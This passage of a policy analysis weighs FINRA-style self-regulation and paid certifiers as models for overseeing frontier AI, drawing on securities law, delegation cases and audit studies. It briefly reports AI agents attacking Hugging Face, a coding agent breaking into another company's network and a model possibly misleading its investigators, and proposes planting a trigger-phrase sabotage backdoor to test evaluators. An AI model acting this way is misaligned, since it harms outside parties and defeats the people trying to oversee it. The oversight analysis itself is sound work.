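4. If the two sides do not settle, a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, hears the case. It might impose a $400,000 fine and suspend two brokers.
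5. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court.

Brokers complain that this process is too harsh. FINRA commissioned two outside experts to review it, and in 2026 they made 24 recommendations, according to the National Law Review. One would let firms challenge unreasonable demands for information in front of a neutral decision maker. Another would set time limits on cases, which FINRA generally lacks. Representative Lisa McClain objects that investors with complaints must use FINRA's "industry-run private justice system". Her bill would move FINRA's powers to the SEC, but The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reported in March 2026 that the bill had made little progress. FINRA carries out thousands of examinations a year, paid for mostly by industry fees, and the SEC would need the staff to take them over.

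### The Stanford fraud

Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua, partly through a Texas brokerage that belonged to FINRA. The fraud collapsed in 2009, and a committee of FINRA's governors reviewed the case that year. It found that at least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 that the certificates might be a fraud, and that FINRA had not investigated the warnings. One reason was that some staff doubted whether a foreign bank's certificates were securities and therefore within FINRA's powers. In 2007 FINRA fined the brokerage $10,000 for misleading sales material about the certificates.

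This is only weak evidence against self-regulation, because the government did no better. SEC examiners in Texas had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997, but the agency did not sue Stanford until 2009. The case is better evidence that regulators may fail to act on problems at the edge of their powers. A body that may only test frontier models before release could learn that a developer's internal coding agent had broken into another company's network, and reasonably conclude that the matter was someone else's responsibility.

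### The Treasury-backed plan

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two new models temporarily, and OpenAI changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. The next month, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a more orderly system, in which an independent regulator, modeled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC, would vet the most powerful models. The plan left open what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

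Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal on July 14. Under his plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to sell the model in the United States. Hassabis wanted the industry to pay most of the cost.

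The SEC knows more than any other agency about overseeing private regulators, but as Thomas points out, it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge tests for biological weapons. Thomas would instead build the supervisor for AI self-regulation from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The plan stalled in the White House when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Li (2026) reports on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new rules, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. An executive order could not have fully copied FINRA anyway, because compulsory membership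 would need a statute.

### An industry body without a supervisor

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the White House's advice. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later The Information, a technology news site, reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and no government agency would oversee it.

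The companies want the body to set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors. They have not decided whether the body should test models itself. They have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Its enforcement powers and membership are unsettled. Li reports that the organizers do not expect to cover Meta or many developers of open models in the first round.

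The leading developers already have a joint safety group, the Frontier Model Forum. As Lawfare observes, it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The new body would also lack all three. It could write better standards than the forum has, but members could leave if they disliked a finding.

An AI self-regulatory body could discourage developers from leaving by denying benefits to outsiders, as brokers once did by refusing them discounts. For example, its members might refuse to sell computing power to a developer without a certified auditor. This would carry antitrust risk. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their private phone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this could violate antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review the decision.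 Government supervision would therefore help protect AI companies from antitrust liability as well as restrain them.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a two-page accord on AI safety. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

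- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Eastland explains in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it still marked a change of attitude. Officials had distrusted the groups best able to evaluate models, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

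In the latest development, officials met the companies on December 3 to set dates. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by January 31.

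Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. No common standard exists yet, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to write one. A company could therefore meet the December 31 deadline by hiring an auditor for a narrow assignment. The accord has no penalty, although a company that advertised it and then ignored it might face a claim for misleading customers or shareholders.

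### Listing standards for AI safety

The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small exchange for companies that commit to long-term planning, has filed proposed AI safety listing standards with the SEC. A company must meet an exchange's listing standards to have its shares listed there. The proposed standards would require an annual independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (Traders Magazine, December 1, 2026). A stock exchange is also a self-regulatory organization, so the SEC must approve the rules. The SEC publishes the proposal for comment and can then take up to 240 days to decide.

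Of the proposals still under way, this one has the firmest legal basis but would probably cover the fewest companies. A company that finds the AI rules too demanding can list on another exchange. Only a handful of companies have ever listed on the Long-Term Stock Exchange, and Anthropic chose Nasdaq for its share sale in November. The exchange's *Listing Standards* already require unusual commitments, such as a published policy on how the board supports long-term goals.

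Congress could remove that choice. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made every exchange require its listed companies to have independent audit committees. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, proposes similar securities rules, with independent audits of the controls most important for AI safety. Those rules would cover developers with listed shares but not private ones.

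The rules could also fail in court. In December 2024 a federal appeals court voted 9–8 to overturn the SEC's approval of a Nasdaq rule on disclosing the diversity of company boards, because the rule had too little to do with the purposes of securities law. The Long-Term Stock Exchange has a better argument than Nasdaq did, since an AI accident could cost shareholders a great deal. Its argument would be weaker if it defended the rules as protection for the public.

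| | FINRA | Treasury-backed plan | Industry standards body | White House accord | Listing standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms take part? | Yes | Undecided | No | No | Only if they list on that exchange |
| Who approves the rules? | The SEC | Probably the SEC | Nobody outside the body | No common rules yet | The SEC |
| Who checks firms? | FINRA's own staff | Undecided | Outside auditors, perhaps also its staff | An auditor that the firm hires | An independent examiner |
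| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Undecided | Undecided | None | Loss of the listing, at most |
| Appeal to government | The SEC, then the courts | Undecided | None | None | The SEC, then the courts |

### Capture, cartels and the replies

Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts that self-regulation could be part of AI policy but not all of it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

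Aiden Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but said people disagreed about who should draft them, who should have a say and who would benefit. Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed an international declaration in which developers agreed to allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. This suggests that Gomez does not oppose safety rules in general, though he has a commercial interest in the dispute.

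Steele fears rules that are too weak and Gomez fears rules that shut out rivals, but the same body could write both kinds. Suppose three large developers agree that every frontier model needs $30 million of testing before release, in areas where their own models already do well. A company with $20 billion in revenue would hardly notice the cost. A company with $200 million might have to give up on its next model. The rule would protect the large developers from competition without making their own models safer.

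Thomas replies that good design can deal with both problems. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a candidate for an independent seat would need the support of both groups. Members would elect the industry governors, so that no company owns a seat. A charge on suppliers of computing power would fund the body, which would weaken each developer's influence over its budget. Thomas also expects members to want strict enforcement against their rivals. This is probably right when a rule hurts one company more than another, but it is much less convincing when a rule would hurt all of them, because they have a common interest in weakening it, as banks did when they lobbied against the fair value rule.

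The Council on Foreign Relations article is more cautious. The public majority on FINRA's board has not ended worries about independence, because public governors can develop conflicts of interest too. The article proposes using money from outside the industry to write the standards and letting companies pay for shared testing equipment. This division is sensible because companies gain most from influencing the text of the standard.

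Other supporters of private bodies distrust the government more than the industry. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. This position has some merit, because the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, while a private board is harder to purge. But the PCAOB is also a private body, and the SEC has replaced nearly all of its members since 2025. A private board is safe from politics only if its supervisor cannot remove its members, and then the public has less control over them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* would resolve this by giving the government the final say over which standards become binding. The body that the three companies are planning lacks this feature, which makes the cartel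 objection hard to answer.

### What a private body may decide for others

The Constitution also limits self-regulation by requiring a public official to keep the real authority when Congress uses private bodies to carry out a law. A 1935 law let the producers of two-thirds of the nation's coal agree with a majority of miners on maximum working hours that would bind every other producer. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let some companies regulate their competitors. Congress then let boards of producers propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in 1940.

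A law that let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write binding testing rules for Cohere, with no agency able to change them, would have the same defect as the 1935 coal law. The three companies' planned body avoids this problem because membership is voluntary.

FINRA resembles the later coal law, at least in how it makes rules. Congress copied much of its design in 2020 when it put a private authority in charge of safety and doping rules for horse racing, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Three federal appeals courts then disagreed about whether the FTC had enough control:

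- The Fifth Circuit struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave it that power within weeks.
- The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023.
- In July 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the amended rulemaking but rejected the enforcement system, in which the authority investigated and punished people before the FTC had any say.
- In September 2024 the Eighth Circuit refused to block the law, including its enforcement system.

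On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court vacated the decisions under review from all three courts and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had decided three days earlier. That case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private nonprofit estimates how much money the fund needs, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the charge on phone companies. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the estimate counts as approved. The Court held 6–3 that this was lawful because the nonprofit only advises the FCC, which makes the decisions.

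The ruling helps a private body that drafts standards or makes calculations much more than one that investigates and punishes. The appeals courts had split over those enforcement powers in cases about horse racing.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington, DC held that FINRA likely could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. FINRA had ordered Alpine, a brokerage in Utah, to stop certain practices, and then tried to expel it in a fast-track proceeding for disobeying. Alpine could have appealed to the SEC, but would probably have gone out of business first. The court let the rest of FINRA's case against Alpine continue. The decision was preliminary and did not question FINRA's power to examine firms.

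An AI regulator would face this problem more often, because timing matters so much to developers. Suppose it refuses to certify a model on the last day of a 30-day review, and the law forbids releasing uncertified models. The developer may lose months of sales if the refusal takes effect before a government official reviews it, but a dangerous model may reach the market if the refusal has to wait for that review. The obvious solution is a short temporary hold followed by a quick government decision. A court might well accept this, since delaying one model is less drastic than expelling a firm from its industry, but no court has yet considered it.

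The Cato article argues that this tension will undo any single FINRA for AI. Tight supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid, and loose supervision lets a private body use public power. The article instead proposes several specialized bodies, each under an agency that knows its subject, such as one on biological risk under the Department of Health and Human Services. The private bodies would research, test and audit, while the agencies would decide whether to punish a company or suspend a model. That division of work is sound, but using several bodies has a practical weakness. One model can pose both cyber and biological risks, so its developer would face several regulators before each release.

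### Limits under state constitutions

States have their own rules on delegation. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), residents of Alhambra, California had proposed an ordinance requiring the city to pay its firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. The California Supreme Court rejected opponents' claim that this handed Alhambra's lawmaking power to Los Angeles. It held that a legislature may leave details to someone else if it makes the basic policy choice itself and there are safeguards against abuse. Los Angeles had no reason to set wages too high because it had to pay them to its own firefighters, and the court accepted this as a safeguard.

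Texas is stricter when the recipient of the power is private. Its legislature had let a foundation of cotton growers set up zones for eradicating the boll weevil, an insect pest, and charge the growers in each zone for the work. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court struck down the arrangement. It listed eight questions for such cases:

1. Can a public body meaningfully review what the private one does?
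2. Do the people affected have adequate representation in its decisions?
3. Does it only make rules, or also apply them to particular people?
4. Does it have a financial or personal interest that conflicts with its public role?
5. Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties?
6. Is its power narrow in time, extent and subject?
7. Does it have special expertise?
8. Has the legislature given it adequate standards to follow?

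### A standard that changes after the state adopts it

Suppose a state requires hospitals that use AI to follow ISO/IEC 42001 "as amended from time to time". If ISO later removes the requirement to document why a hospital left out a safety control, the state's law changes without any action by its legislators or officials.

In Texas this would probably be an unlawful delegation. ISO has expertise and does not punish anyone, but no Texas agency would review the change, patients would have no vote, and the companies whose employees help write the standard would benefit from it. A court might uphold the law by reading it to refer only to the edition that existed when the law passed.

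The outcome in California is less certain. The legislature would have made a policy choice of a kind by requiring hospitals to manage AI risk, but the safeguard in *Kugler* would work badly here. Companies on a standards committee must follow the standards they write, which discourages them from making the standards too strict but not from making them too weak, the greater danger to patients.

The objection to private delegation is weaker when companies can choose whether to follow a standard and gain a legal benefit if they do. Ohio's data security defense depends on the current version of each listed framework, and no company has to follow one. But a customer whose data was stolen could still lose a claim because a private body relaxed its framework. Texas's AI law protects some companies that follow the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI. NIST is a public agency, so the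 rules on private delegation would not apply in the same way, but the law also accepts other recognized frameworks, some of them private.

A state can avoid most of this trouble by having an agency adopt each new edition. If that is too slow, the legislature can let a new edition take effect after, say, 180 days unless the agency objects. Congress uses a similar rule for ASTM's toy standard, and the FCC's 14-day rule survived in *Consumers' Research*. But an agency exercises little control by not objecting, and a Texas court asking whether the state meaningfully reviews private decisions might want evidence that someone at the agency had read the new edition.

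### A state that only designates certifiers

California's SB 813 raises little difficulty because a state agency decides who can be an IVO, and an IVO's findings are private opinions that do not bind anyone. Even with official approval of its competence, an IVO has much less power than the Texas cotton growers had.

The bills in Ohio and Minnesota would be easier to challenge, because an IVO could loosen its targets, and so widen the presumption that protects developers, before any official approved the change. Until that approval, a private firm paid by developers would control part of an injured person's case in court. An Ohio court would not have to follow the Texas questions, but Ohio could remove the problem by requiring approval before changes take effect.

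The compulsory system in the recommendations Newsom released in November 2026 falls between these cases. CalMatters reports that the state would set the minimum standards, referring to national and international ones, and could revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence. IVOs would turn the standards into tests. If a failed test were only evidence for a state agency, an official would still decide what happened to the model. If a failed test automatically stopped a release, a private firm would be making the decision, and a developer could use *Alpine* and *Kugler* to challenge it. The legislature can prevent that by giving the agency a few days to confirm or reverse each failure, but the agency would need its own engineers to review the failures properly.

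## Evidence on certifiers paid by the companies they check

California's law forbids an IVO to charge a fee that depends on its findings, but it lets a developer choose, pay and replace its IVO. Many other schemes for checking companies work similarly, and researchers have measured how well some of them perform. The best evidence comes from an experiment in India, where auditors of polluting factories became far more honest once the factories stopped choosing and paying them. Research on website privacy seals and American hospitals is less conclusive, and there seems to be no comparable study of the people who evaluate AI models.

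### Polluting factories in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The system had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI bill. An audit firm could check the same factory for at most three years in a row, a team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports.

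Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the results were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but properly taking and analyzing the samples at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. They covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

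- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a payment from the factory.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

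Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the 240 factories that still hired their own auditors. Nobody had warned those auditors. About 29 percent of their readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, the auditors reported 7 percent of readings over the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent over it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

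The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the factories that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from better firms choosing the new system.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28 percent. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very dirty factories, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the economists capped the most extreme readings. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern.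 It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

The economists introduced the changes as a package, because 473 factories were too few to test each change separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund or the rechecks. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus made auditors' reports more truthful, because reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, although actual pollution was probably falling. But something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately on their ordinary clients after the colleges had rechecked their work.

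The economists argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could collect the higher fee without measuring anything if no one rechecked the results, and auditors known for leniency would still win more clients if they were not assigned at random.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organization that supported the study, reports that in 2019 officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves and nobody was repeating the measurements on site. The permanent system may therefore work less well than the experiment did. The pollution regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but adopted none.

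### Privacy seals that attracted worse websites

Gujarat's factories had to be audited, but certification under SB 813 is voluntary. The companies that seek a voluntary certificate may be worse than those that don't.

In the 2000s, websites paid the company TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for a seal vouching for their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to check them for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4 percent) failed, compared with 2.5 percent of the roughly 528,000 sites without it. Sites with the seal still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms,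 which have more ways to fail.

Companies with a seal can be less trustworthy on average than companies without one, even if the certifier rejects some bad applicants, because bad companies may be more likely to apply. Suppose there are 1,000 honest online shops and 100 dishonest ones. Only 100 of the honest shops apply, since most already have loyal customers, while 30 of the dishonest shops apply because they have more to gain from looking trustworthy. The certifier catches half of the dishonest applicants and approves everyone else. Of the 115 shops with a seal, 15 are dishonest, or 13 percent, compared with about 9 percent of the shops without one, so shoppers would have reason to be more wary of a shop with the seal.

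That certifier rejected 15 of its 130 applicants, or about 12 percent. TRUSTe (2006) gave the same figure in defending its program against an early version of Edelman's work, and added that every successful applicant had to change something first. These claims may have been true even if the seal misled people.

TRUSTe had a better defense, because its rules did not limit how much email a site could send or what programs it could offer. A site could therefore fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answers that users do not study a certifier's rules and instead take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. People could easily misread an AI certificate the same way, because few will know whether it covers a model or only the developer's management.

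BBBOnLine, a stricter rival run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It required applicants to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites failed. That is too few sites to be sure that its seal was better than none. But the program had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 certificates, and then closed to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

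The Federal Trade Commission endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to broad privacy regulation. In November 2014 it announced a settlement with TRUSTe, a seal provider, over charges that TRUSTe had skipped annual reviews of certified companies more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013 while telling the public that it reviewed every company each year. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

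TRUSTe also ran an FTC-approved "safe harbor" program under the federal children's privacy law, which treats a website as complying if it follows an approved program's rules. The final order from the FTC (2015) let TRUSTe keep this role but required more detailed annual reports and ten years of records. The charges show that a certifier with official approval could neglect certificates outside the approved program for about seven years before the agency that had approved it acted, though they do not show that TRUSTe skipped reviews in the children's program.

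### Hospitals and the inspectors they pay

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. A hospital can have a state agency inspect it, or pay a private accreditor whose approval counts as meeting the conditions. The Joint Commission is the largest accreditor.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that states had inspected. The study used the records of more than 4.2 million Medicare patients, according to Crist's Reuters Health article. Death rates did not differ, and accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer patients. Patients at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those at hospitals with other accreditors.

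The study does not support the expectation that private accreditation improves on public inspection. It is mildly reassuring about conflicts of interest, since hospitals that paid their inspectors did no worse than the others. But hospitals choose their route, so the two groups may differ in ways that hide an effect. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, also objects that studies should measure the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve, and cites 170 studies of accreditation and certification, 79 percent of them favorable.

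A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 15 studies in which accreditation was associated with better clinical outcomes and five in which it made no difference. Some of the 15 compared hospitals that followed an accreditor's standards closely with hospitals that did not. Those studies better support the claim that the standards matter than the claim that a paid accreditor enforces them as well as a state would.

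The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) also tests the accreditors directly, traditionally by sending state inspectors to a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The main result is the disparity rate, which The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* describes as a measure of the serious deficiencies that an accreditor did not cite. For example, if state inspectors revisit 100 hospitals and find serious problems at 30, and the accreditor reported comparable problems at only 10 of those 30, the disparity rate is 20 percent.

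Some of the missed problems may have arisen after the accreditor left, which makes the rate a little unfair to accreditors. CMS has been testing another method, in which observers accompany the accreditor's inspectors and score their work. It made 30 such visits in the 2019 fiscal year, paused the trial that August, and resumed it in 2024, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The visits show whether inspectors know their job, but they are a poor test of how inspectors work alone, because most people work harder when someone is watching. CMS suspended its hospital re-inspections during the pandemic and did not release its report on the 2021 fiscal year until September 2025.

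Accreditors also sell advice to the hospitals they accredit. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2024) proposed to bar this before a hospital's first inspection, in the 12 months before a later one, or in response to a complaint. CMS cited the disparity rates as one reason for tightening its oversight. Accreditors with poor rates would also have to submit a public correction plan.

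### Who pays for evaluations of AI models

Developers arrange much of the outside testing of their own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments use only public information and publicly available products. When a developer allows deeper access, it usually does so through a private contract, and it can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the evaluator publishes.

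Contracts between AI developers and evaluators are rarely public, so outsiders often cannot tell what a developer pays evaluators such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. METR, another evaluator, has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, but it does use free access and computing credits.

In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 of free credits for the work, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read more than 70,000 messages that about 1,200 agents had exchanged. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation"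 because it relied so heavily on AI.

There is no sign that METR was lenient with OpenAI, and its openness about these weaknesses counts in its favor. But an evaluator that needs $400,000 of computing for a single incident will struggle to work without the developer's help.

Evaluators also need developers' permission to come back. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's auditor registry law, told a reporter that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is secondhand, but METR's Rif Saurous described similar pressure at a state Senate hearing.

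In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter about these problems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. They want developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that developers give several evaluation groups as much access as the company's own safety staff. Using several groups is probably the more useful request, because a developer gains little from one group's silence if another can report the same problem.

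### AI Assurance Levels

Evaluators' access varies so much that readers learn little about a model from the label "independently tested." Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
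| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's word, and examine risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust, across all the relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Most current assessments probably fall short of AAL-1, since they use only public information. Even at AAL-1, a developer that wanted to deceive an auditor might well succeed. A state agency could therefore use the scale by requiring IVOs to state the level of every assessment. A company could then no longer advertise a week of testing through its public chatbot as an inspection.

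Brundage and colleagues also point out that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes. They want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

The paper has more than 40 authors, several of whom work for organizations that could sell or carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. This is a reason for some caution about its call for many more audits, but less of a reason to doubt its criticism of current ones, since that criticism reflects poorly on the evaluators.

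### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence that it works | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The state assigns the certifier | Large effect in Gujarat, but only as part of a package | There are few qualified evaluators to assign |
| A pooled fund pays the certifier | The same | Money does not guarantee access to models |
| Re-inspection | The same, with tentative signs of a separate effect | Two honest evaluators may disagree |
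| Rotation | Weak, since Gujarat's auditors cheated despite a three-year limit | Each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems |
| Certifier liability | No measured effect | Certifiers may refuse the work |

When certifiers are paid from a common fund, their income doesn't depend on pleasing the client, and someone other than the client can set the price. SB 813 lets an IVO charge a "reasonable market rate", but in Gujarat the market rate was too low to pay for a real audit. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into such a fund for AI evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A fund would do less for a group like METR, which already refuses fees but depends on the developer for access. To fix that, the state would have to assign the evaluator and require the developer to let it in.

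**Re-inspection** is the easiest remedy to add where companies choose their certifiers, as in Medicare. It would probably be weaker on its own, because a lenient certifier could still attract clients until someone caught it. It is also vulnerable to budget cuts and emergencies. Gujarat left it out, and CMS suspended it for hospitals when the pandemic began. Rechecking a sample of auditors' work is cheaper than having the government inspect everyone. A companion study by the Gujarat economists found that extra state inspections were a costly way to get a few factories to clean up, according to a summary on Grantome.

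Gujarat required factories to change auditors after three years, but a factory could replace one lenient auditor with another. Rotation might work better if the state chose the new auditor, though most of the benefit might then come from the state's choice rather than from rotation. In 2002 three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation for company auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

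**Liability.** Edelman suggests making privacy certifiers liable when they carelessly approve a bad site. TRUSTe's own terms told users not to rely on its seal, so it faced little risk from a mistake. Experience with liability elsewhere is mixed. The lawsuits over PIP breast implants had different results in France and Germany. When Congress exposed credit rating agencies to liability, they refused to let issuers quote their ratings. The threat of liability or of losing a license also has little effect if nobody is likely to discover a certifier's mistakes. Auditors in Gujarat were dishonest even though the regulator could strike them off.

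### How far the pollution results carry over to AI

AI evaluators almost certainly face the same pressure to please their clients as other certifiers, and it may be stronger for them. An auditor in Gujarat who wanted to help a factory had to invent a number, whereas an AI evaluator can help a developer without lying, by choosing an easier test or stopping a little early. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial even if they try.

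Evaluators' concern for their reputations may offset this pressure. A small group of well-known evaluators has more to lose from a scandal than one of the 40 or so audit firms in the experiment, and METR would lose much of its influence if other researchers stopped trusting it. But the credit rating agencies were also few and well known, so reputation may not be enough.

The remedies carry over to AI less easily, because the experiment depended on engineering colleges repeating the auditors' readings at the same pipe or chimney. Two AI evaluators can do something similar for frequent harms by asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing the results. Tests for rare and dangerous abilities are much harder to repeat. One team may get a model to explain how to make a toxin after two weeks of effort, while another gives up after two days and reports that the model can't do it. Paying evaluators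 to agree with each other, as Gujarat paid auditors to match the colleges, might encourage them all to stop testing too early.

A state could instead test evaluators with models that have known flaws. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical design by Rahman (2012), in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the agency might ask a developer to train a model to sabotage code whenever it sees a certain phrase, then give the model to an IVO without disclosing the flaw. An IVO might miss the flaw because it was lazy or because its tools were inadequate, but the agency would want to know in either case. The method would not show how well the IVO finds flaws that nobody planted.

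Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms. With only a dozen large AI developers and perhaps three or four capable evaluators, each evaluator would probably work for the same developer repeatedly, even if the state assigned them at random. Duflo and colleagues also expect assignments of more than a year to work better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI evaluator surely would.

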